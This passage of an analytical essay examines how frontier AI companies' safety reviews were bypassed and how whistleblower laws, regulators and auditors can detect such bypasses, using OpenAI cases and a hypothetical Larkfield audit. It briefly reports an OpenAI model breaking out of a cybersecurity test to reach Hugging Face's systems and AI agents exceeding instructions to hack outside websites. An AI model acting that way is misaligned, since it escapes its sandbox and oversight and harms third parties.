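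Microsoft changed its position after the whistleblower's report and scrutiny from the press, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They cited the New York Times and referred to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave the same account in May 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as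 the technology gets more powerful". An investigator would still want to know whether Campbell saw this herself or heard about it from colleagues.

Microsoft's reversal is the most persuasive evidence here, because the company had already denied the claim and had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. Kokotajlo and Campbell had both worked at OpenAI and may have heard the story from the same people, so their accounts shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

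Nobody now seems to dispute that Microsoft ran the test without the board's prior approval. Much remains unknown, including who at Microsoft decided to run it, how many people used the model and whether the decision-makers thought a small trial counted as a release. An authorised exception would make the test a waiver rather than a bypass, but none of the accounts mentions one.

If the board never reviewed the version that people in India used, someone skipped a required step, but if it reviewed that version later, the review came after the decision it was supposed to inform. Microsoft's 2023 statement that the companies had put GPT-4 through the process fits both possibilities, because it could be true even though an earlier version had already reached the public. The sentence in Larkfield's safety report was similarly true of one version and misleading about another. To find the problem,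 an auditor would have to compare the date of the board's approval with the date the first outside user got access to the model.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board should have been among the first to hear about the India test, but according to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, author of *The Optimist* (2025), it was not. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), which summarises an excerpt from the book, says that the independent directors learned of the unapproved test informally. It also wrongly implies that GPT-4 was already out when the test took place.

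Hagey also describes a dispute about other approvals. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the same excerpt. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. If so, Altman would have given the board a false report, and OpenAI would also have bypassed review if it released either of the other two without approval. The committee's minutes should show how many it approved, and a director could have asked for them at the time.

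Toner had already made a broader version of this complaint in 2024, after she left the board. Silicon UK quoted her saying Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". OpenAI responded by citing an independent review of the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. According to Fortune (2024), the review found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners.

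That reply doesn't answer Toner's claim. The board could have received false information about a safety approval even if it fired Altman for reasons unrelated to product safety. The list in OpenAI's statement also omits what Altman told the board, which was the subject of the complaint.

In Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that directors routinely lacked information about major developments and learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026). Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Both had voted to remove Altman, so they had reason to defend that decision. Their testimony supports the claim that the board was poorly informed, but it can't show what happened to a particular model.

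Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether this was true, she replied "No". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

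Peters doesn't name the model, but it was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. TechCrunch reported a very similar episode from Hagey's book, in which Altman claimed that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, and the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

By Murati's account, Altman claimed that a waiver existed, she asked the lawyer who had supposedly granted it, and the review went ahead. If that is right, this was a near miss and not a bypass. An auditor can check a claimed waiver the same way, with one phone call. If Murati had believed Altman, the files might have contained nothing about the waiver, since a lawyer has no reason to record an exemption he never granted.

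Her testimony does not establish what Altman believed. He may have invented the exemption or misunderstood something Kwon said about a narrower question. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to criticise him. But she testified under oath, described her complaint as "completely management related" and also criticised the board for firing Altman.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. That conflicts with Murati's account if both were talking about the same model. I trust Murati over Molo here because she described what she had done herself, while Molo was giving an expert witness facts he hoped to prove. The expert, former law school dean David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of a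 board's duties, but it isn't evidence that the release happened as Molo described.

The jury rejected Musk's suit that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict doesn't help either, because the jury could reject Musk's legal claims against the company without deciding which versions of GPT-4 the safety board had approved.

### A single week for GPT-4o

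OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post article published two months later and reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

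OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The newspaper also spoke to a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests. He spoke anonymously, as the critics had, and defended the work but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

Both sides agree that the evaluations took place in a single week, which is the most important fact, but they disagree about whether that was good enough. Each of the main details in the article has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

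| Detail | Why it is worrying | Why it may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Testers did the evaluations in one week | Employees complained about the timing | The team's representative said a week was enough to complete the tests |
| OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began | Leaders may already have decided to launch | A company can cancel a party, and staff expected the model to pass |
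| The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results | The advisers may have been unable to question a doubtful result | They knew in advance and could set time aside |
| Leaders agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the new one produced alarming results | The launch date would hold whatever the tests found | They had an alternative that did not depend on the new version passing |

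The party is weak evidence because companies plan events, advertising and press briefings long before a product is ready, and someone who expects a model to pass will plan for a launch. It would matter much more if leaders had approved the release itself before they saw the results.

The fallback plan is better evidence, and on the whole it favours OpenAI. At Larkfield, the head of product used a test of an earlier version to justify releasing a new one. OpenAI's leaders instead planned to release the earlier version if the new one failed, so customers would still have received a model that the team had tested. The plan also suggests that the tests could have changed the decision. But the plan would have worked only if someone had time to recognise an alarming result, which the advisers' limited time makes less certain.

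The preparations also show that the team took the work seriously. It did practice runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team would probably have spent less if it had considered the work a formality.

The alleged bypass is that OpenAI cut a testing step short. But neither the critics nor OpenAI mentioned a rule setting a minimum length for the tests, and without one, a one-week test could be poor practice and still comply with the framework. The insider's remark about failing at the process could mean that staff broke a rule, or that they had hoped for better from the framework's first real use.

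Five dates from OpenAI's files could resolve much of this:

- when the testers received the version that OpenAI planned to release
- when they finished the last required test
- when the Safety Advisory Group received the results
- when leaders approved the launch
- when the first customers got access

If OpenAI's leaders approved the launch before the review's results arrived, the review came too late to inform their decision, and that counts as a bypass however long the review took. If the results arrived first, whether the advisers had enough time is a matter of judgement.

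Insiders made the story public by talking to reporters. Employees had first complained about the timing inside OpenAI, apparently without getting more time. The published account includes no leaked document, so the company's partial admission is especially valuable because it confirms the single week without relying on the three critics.

OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time in future. SecureBio began its work on GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before the model's release in 2026, which is consistent with that promise. But one outside study of biological risk can't show how long OpenAI's own testers had.

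### What Congress asked and what it learned

Ten days after the Post's article, five senators led by Brian Schatz sent OpenAI twelve questions, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. The senators asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of computing power for safety research, whether outside experts could test its models before release, and how staff could raise concerns. They also asked whether it would remove contract terms that could stop critics from selling their shares in sales the company arranged. The promise not to cancel vested equity did not address those terms, and shares are worth little to a holder who cannot sell them.

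None of the senators' twelve questions was about whether OpenAI had completed the required review of GPT-4o or any other model. The senators listed the Post's article among the reports behind their letter, but the only question that cites it is about outside testing, so a company could have answered every question fully without mentioning a bypassed review.

Kwon replied for OpenAI on July 31. In the passages Warren and Trahan quote, he wrote that the company had introduced an anonymous Integrity Line in March (OpenAI's later announcement says April) and had voided non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. He also wrote that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain capability threshold, and that OpenAI was moving towards an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. These descriptions of channels and procedures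 don't show whether staff had followed the procedures for an earlier release.

On August 8, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for "a detailed accounting of all instances" in which its products had bypassed safety protocols, an explanation of when a product may skip review, and a chart of who can veto a release. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what resulted from them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined any of the employees who made them. A complete answer would have given the public its first figures on how insiders' reports relate to known bypasses.

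A company could still have left the GPT-4 Turbo episode off its list, because in Murati's account the model did go through the board. Auditors should therefore also ask for near misses, including every time someone claimed an exemption that did not exist.

OpenAI had no duty to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress is a request, not a subpoena. The figures that Warren and Trahan wanted were still not public when the AI Whistleblower Initiative later compared companies' reporting systems. In September 2024, OpenAI announced changes, including independent governance of safety, but presented them as the result of a 90-day review by its Safety and Security Committee, not as an answer to Congress.

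The letter from Warren and Trahan also shows how easily claims can be separated from their original source and context. They attributed the words "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" to the right-to-warn letter, which doesn't contain them. Kokotajlo had given a loss of confidence as his own reason for resigning. They also put a former employee's remark about "rushed and not very solid" safety work straight after their account of GPT-4o's release. The Post attributes that remark to William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests. He was describing a pattern he had noticed earlier, so his remark can't corroborate the complaints about GPT-4o.

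Warren and Trahan were right, however, that OpenAI's staff appeared to have aired their concerns publicly only after a product was out. The GPT-4o story was published two months after the launch, and the missing approval in India became public about a year and a half after the test. By then, publicity could no longer stop the release in question, though it could lead to better procedures for the next one.

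Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, testified under his own name before a Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared that the company would miss an important danger in a future system. Like Jan Leike's complaint about safety culture, this is a claim about a weak process. Saunders did not identify a model whose review OpenAI had skipped or a test that it had cut short.

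He was much more specific about security. He said that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An auditor could check this claim against old access settings and the dates when OpenAI fixed the flaws, without deciding how much rigour is enough.

Saunders also appended the right-to-warn letter to his testimony. He asked for legal protection for employees who report problems and a clear point of contact for their reports, which he said would help the senators hear from other insiders.

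## Complaints to regulators and the laws that govern them

By December 2026, California and the European Union had provided some of the legal protection and reporting channels that William Saunders asked the Senate for. Public authorities can order a company to hand over its files, so they could check a story like the Larkfield tester's much more easily than a journalist could. But no publicly known complaint from an insider to a regulator documents a skipped safety review. The best-known complaint was about agreements that might have kept staff from going to regulators.

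### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about agreements the company had asked staff to sign. According to the Washington Post, which obtained their letter, the agreements' ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Staff also needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any government reward for a tip.

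The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule. The SEC can act on an agreement's wording without proving that it kept anyone silent. In 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI was also privately held, so the case was a close precedent for at least one of the allegations against it.

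OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. That didn't fully answer the complaint, because a company can allow criticism and still require staff to ask permission before they talk to the government.

AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The agency may never have opened an investigation, or it may have closed one quietly. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI in August 2024 to ask about any SEC investigation and how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. A truthful answer of zero requests would have been hard to interpret, since employees who feared the company's reaction wouldn't have asked.

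An auditor could check most of this complaint by reading the agreements. None of its allegations is about a skipped test. The complaint matters mainly because the agreements could have kept a report about a skipped test from reaching any federal agency, which makes the silence of OpenAI's staff before mid-2024 less reassuring.

The SEC could take an interest in a skipped review if the company misled investors about it, which might violate securities law. A company might do this by falsely saying that it tests every model before release. This matters more now that AI companies are selling shares to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic was pitching investors on one of the largest share sales in history, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An insider who reported such a false statement to the SEC could earn a share of the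 penalty under the Dodd-Frank Act. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's protections cover only people who have reported to the SEC, so a tester who had told only a manager would have to rely on other laws.

### When skipping a test breaks no law

Before 2026, most American whistleblower laws would have been little help to the Larkfield tester. They protect people who report illegal conduct, and as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, a company can break its own policy without breaking the law.

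*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government. Federal workers can report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken the law, but protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also require a legal violation, and the three advocates name New York as the exception.

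The table compares three attempts to fill this gap.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, among others | Employees working on AI; a June 2026 version adds contractors |
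| About what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office | The company or the government |

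### California makes the framework binding

SB 53 narrows the gap by requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

If Larkfield were that large, it might have broken the law twice, by skipping the test and by publishing the sentence about L3's safeguards. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but Larkfield would struggle to use that excuse because the author of the safety report had looked for a result on the final version and found none.

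An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a report is true, so the tester would probably keep the law's protection even if the chief safety officer turned out to have granted an exception. If Larkfield dismissed the tester and the tester sued, the tester would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate reasons.

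Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The objection is fair for the rule on reporting dangers, but the law separately protects employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself, however small the danger. The second protection is much more useful for bypassed reviews, because a tester who never got to run a test can't know how dangerous the model is.

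A more serious problem is that the law covers so few people. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). At Larkfield, the tester is clearly responsible for assessing risk, and the person who wrote the safety report probably is too. That may not be true of the engineer who set up the final version or the product manager, who knows that nobody asked for an exception.

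"Illusion" is too strong a word, though, at least for bypassed reviews, because an older California law would probably protect the engineer and the product manager. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a state statute to the government or to a superior, and failing to follow a published framework is now such a breach. Outside contractors might not be protected by either law.

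All of this depends on the wording of the published framework, so an employee thinking of reporting a bypass should save a reference to the exact sentence that requires the skipped step.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's process for safety concerns and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no such schedule for replying to reporters, but the law binds both companies when it covers a report. An auditor could easily check the monthly updates, since each one should have a date.

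Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregate information about reports from covered employees. It could include the first official count of insiders' reports about frontier AI, but that count would be of little use for tracking bypassed reviews unless it listed reports about them separately.

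### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2025, it opened an online tool that lets insiders report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. Officials can send questions back through the tool, so a tester who left out a version number could supply it later without giving a name.

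The EU's whistleblower directive, which member states carry out through their own laws, has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2, 2026, more than eight months after the reporting tool became available. Before then, people who used the tool had confidentiality, but they were protected against dismissal only if their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety.

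The directive protects far more people than SB 53, including former employees and contractors. Whistleblowers can go to an authority without complaining internally first. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months. The directive protects people who go to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

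A bypassed review is less clearly illegal in Europe than in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't make every step in a company's own framework a legal duty. A company that skipped one of its tests could argue that the others were enough. That argument would be harder for companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, because they have committed to carrying out their frameworks.

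Many people who could witness a bypass work outside the EU. A tester in San Francisco could send the AI Office useful information but would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

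### The federal bill and the future of state law

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create the first federal protections written specifically for AI employees. AIWI says the bill would make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable, let whistleblowers take their cases to open court instead of private arbitration, and offer remedies such as double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

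The federal bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects, but it could give weaker protection to people who report bypassed reviews. No federal law requires AI companies to follow their own frameworks, so the Larkfield tester would have to argue that the missing test created a substantial and specific danger. The tester might honestly be able to say only that nobody knows whether L3 is dangerous. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports that a company violated its published safety rules.

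California's protection could also disappear. If Congress overrode the duty to follow a published framework, skipping a test might again be legal, and the protections for people who report it would lose much of their value. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden them. Neither has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

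By December, the most prominent proposals had moved away from overriding state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It finds that none of them would override stronger state laws. One is from Trahan, who had co-led the June proposal.

Any of these bills could change what insiders need to report. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment. If a test became a federal requirement, skipping it would violate federal law, so Grassley's bill would clearly protect someone who reported it. Evaluators inside the company might also notice a cancelled test themselves. But most of the SAFE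 AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

### What regulators and courts have learned from insiders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is conducting the largest known inquiry into AI companies' safety practices. It confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

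Insiders' reports played no publicly known part in the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites, as background, the companies' own disclosures that their AI agents had gone beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites. Curi also ties the demands to safety incidents, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* mentions no complaint from staff. A confidential tip remains possible, because the FTC has said very little about the inquiry and would have good reason to protect a source.

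An FTC inquiry could uncover a bypassed review, whatever started it. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law that requires safety tests. It could compare a company's public claims about testing with its internal records. At Larkfield, an investigator could start with the claim that specialists had tested L3's safeguards and ask the head of product about it under oath. The FTC would still have to know which of hundreds of sentences to check, and it could learn that from a tip.

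In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than damages. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on news reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems and on executives' own statements about the dangers of AI. It cites no whistleblower or former employee. If the groups had an insider's account of a skipped review, they would probably have put it near the front.

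The suit could still produce insider evidence. If it survives the companies' early objections, the groups' lawyers can request internal documents and question staff under oath, and people who would never file a complaint may have to answer. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was not about enforcing safety rules, but it led to sworn testimony from Mira Murati about a claimed exemption from review and from Rosie Campbell about the GPT-4 test in India.

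Other appeals to the authorities have also concerned matters other than bypassed safety reviews. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees joined an appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's planned restructuring. Their appeal was about control of OpenAI, not its safety tests. An outside group has accused OpenAI of breaking its published safety rules, but the group relied on documents rather than a tip.

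Insiders have had more visible influence on lawmakers than on regulators. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motivation for Senate talks on an AI safety bill. A general warning like Coxon's can persuade a senator that the law should change, but an investigator needs to know which model was involved, when, and which result is missing.

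The absence of public complaints is weak evidence that no insider has complained. Regulators usually keep complaints confidential, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was four months old.

### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

Little is known about AI whistleblowers, so researchers have looked to other industries for clues about what makes people report. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news coverage to record 58 pieces of information, and gave a range where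 they couldn't settle a point.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in this sample appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third also seemed to bear a grudge. Their tips had succeeded, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a tip just because the person who sent it is angry.

Money played a part in 27% of the cases and could have been the sole motive in only one. This doesn't mean that rewards fail, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards mainly because of experiments, economic theory and the success of the SEC's programme, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalty. They suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a higher percentage because they risk very lucrative careers.

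A whistleblower reward set as a percentage of the fine would be small under SB 53 as it stands. Thirty per cent of the law's maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, less than a fifth of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Beri and Baker also want penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law, which would increase the rewards too.

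Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think their sample understates the true share because a named person makes a better news story, and they suggest that severe stress may also have kept people from protecting themselves. The fraud studies by ACFE and by Dyck and colleagues differ on how common anonymity is. Even if the sample were representative, with only 30 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

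Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. An organisation that ignores internal reports may therefore only delay a complaint to a regulator.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only people whose tips succeeded. Without cases in which a tip failed or a witness said nothing, Beri and Baker can't establish which conditions lead people to report. The cases are also famous and mostly American, and many come from government agencies.

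The wrongdoing was also ongoing in 80% of the cases and typically lasted about three years, whereas Larkfield's bypass was over in days. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, but the Larkfield tester knows only that someone cancelled a test. Someone with partial knowledge is more likely to send a mistaken tip, or to send none for fear of being wrong.

A regulator also needs enough staff to sort the good tips from the bad. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker put its team at only 30 to 50 employees, or at least about 500 tips each. An AI office would presumably receive far fewer tips, but each might require someone to read a safety framework and compare versions of a model.

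Beri and Baker therefore suggest that an AI whistleblower office include advisers who help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. Before accusing anyone, the Larkfield tester could ask such an adviser whether the framework accepts a result from an earlier version and who may grant an exception.

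## How much a tip proves and how to test it

A specific, first-hand report of a bypassed safety review is a good reason to examine the records, but it is seldom enough on its own to conclude that the bypass happened. If one release in twenty involves a bypass, such a report might raise the probability for a particular release from 5% to about 44%. A general warning from someone who resigns might raise it to only about 10%. The rest of the proof has to come from records and other witnesses.

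### From a complaint to a claim that can be checked

Suppose that two weeks after Larkfield releases its next model, L4, the company's internal auditors receive an anonymous message: "They signed off on L4 before the testing was done. Everyone knows it."

The International Organization for Standardization publishes guidance for such cases, *Internal investigations of organizations* (2023), whose typical users include internal auditors. It puts a preliminary assessment and a decision about scope before evidence collection. At Larkfield, the auditor would start by rewriting the message to name a control, a release, a date and a person: "The executive who approves releases approved L4 on Monday, February 9, before the specialists had finished the required safeguards test."

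The rewritten claim is easier to prove wrong. In the original, "testing" might have meant a study that no rule requires, and "signed off" might have meant approval of the advertising. If the auditor can't fill in one of the four parts, the next step is to ask the source through the anonymous channel.

The auditor also needs to know what the source saw and what they only heard. Suppose a source in communications saw the approval arrive on Monday afternoon, and that evening a tester told them they still had sessions to run. The source witnessed the approval but not the unfinished testing. The second-hand part is still useful because it leads the auditor to a tester who would know. A claim that "everyone knows it" adds nothing until the auditor learns who "everyone" is and how they found out.

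Asking that tester directly about Monday evening would probably expose the source, since the tester may have told only one person. The auditor could instead review L4 together with two other releases and ask the same questions about all three. Only one or two people should see the original message. The reviews of the other two releases should be genuine, so that nobody has to lie about why the auditor is asking.

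### Securing and comparing the records

The auditor should copy the records before anyone involved learns of the inquiry. An article on the legal news site Mondaq recommends preserving documents as soon as an allegation surfaces and keeping their metadata intact, including the record of when each file was created or changed. This matters at Larkfield because the claim is about the order of two events. If a tester emailed the auditor a fresh copy of the report, it might carry the wrong date. The auditor should get the originals from the IT department and note who copied each file and when.

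The records give these times:

| Event | Time in the record | Time at Larkfield's office |
|---|---|---|
| The executive approves L4 | Monday, 3:15 pm, office time | Monday, 3:15 pm |
| The last test session ends | Tuesday, 1:40 am, universal time | Monday, 5:40 pm |
| The testers save their report | Tuesday, 6:00 pm, universal time | Tuesday, 10:00 am |
| The first customers get access | Wednesday, 5:00 pm, universal time | Wednesday, 9:00 am |

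The last test session ended 2 hours and 25 minutes after the approval. It appears to have ended the next day because the test system uses universal time, which is eight hours ahead of the office. The date on the report could also be misleading, because people normally write up a test after they finish it.

### Interviews and the answer of the accused

Next, the auditor interviews the testers one at a time, before they can compare memories. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises investigators to consider alternative explanations, seek corroboration and stay open to changing their minds. Here the late session might have been an optional extra, or the approval might have been a draft. The auditor can rule out the first explanation because the test plan lists 20 required sessions and the testers had completed only 18 by 3:15 pm, and the second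 because the approval system marks the entry as final.

One tester remembers finishing on the previous Friday, but the log shows that she ran a session on Monday. When the auditor shows her the log, she recalls staying late. Her mistake was honest, but without the log it would have counted as evidence against a true report.

The executive should have a chance to answer before the auditor reaches a conclusion. *ISO 370008:2023*, an article from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, lists denying this right among the errors that can spoil an investigation, along with omitted findings and badly documented evidence. The auditor can now ask about the times in the log without mentioning that anyone sent a report.

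The executive explains that the approval was conditional and produces a message sent to the head of product at 3:20 pm: "Stop the launch if the last two sessions find anything." The message is genuine, and the sessions found nothing. But Larkfield's framework has no provision for conditional approvals, and the chief safety officer confirms that nobody asked for an exception.

The claim is therefore substantiated, because the executive approved L4 before the testers had finished a required test and without an authorised exception. The auditor should also report the executive's condition and that customers got access only after testing ended. The auditor should not add that L4 was unsafe or that the executive acted in bad faith, having no evidence of either.

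Slightly different facts would have led to a different conclusion:

| What the auditor finds instead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Monday's entry was a draft, and final approval came on Tuesday at noon | Refuted |
| The chief safety officer had recorded an exception the previous Friday | Refuted, because a late test with a valid waiver is not a bypass |
| Larkfield deletes test logs after ten days, and the testers disagree about when they finished | Unresolved |

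Managers may treat an "unresolved" tip as a refuted one. To prevent this, the auditor should write down which record is missing, who should have kept it and what it would have settled. If Larkfield's own rules required staff to keep the log for a year, its deletion is a separate failure that the auditor can prove.

### The chance that a report is right

Before any of this checking, the chance that a report is right depends on how common bypasses are, how often a bypass leads to a report, and how often a clean release leads to one by mistake. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the three. Let B stand for a release with a bypass, C for a clean release and R for a report. P(B | R) is the chance of a bypass given that someone has reported one:

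P(B | R) = P(R | B) × P(B) / [P(R | B) × P(B) + P(R | C) × P(C)]

Nobody knows the true figures for AI companies, so these are invented. Suppose 5% of releases have a bypass, and a specific first-hand report follows 30% of those releases and 2% of clean ones. Then:

P(B | R) = 0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.034 ≈ 44%

At these rates, 50 of every 1,000 releases have a bypass, and 15 of those lead to a report. Of the 950 clean releases, 19 also lead to a report. The auditor receives 34 reports, of which 15 are right. A report is 15 times as likely after a bypass as after a clean release, yet more than half of all reports are wrong because clean releases are so much more common.

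A 44% chance is far too low to accuse anyone but high enough to justify an investigation. An auditor would have to examine about 20 releases picked at random to find one bypass, but only two or three if they followed up specific reports.

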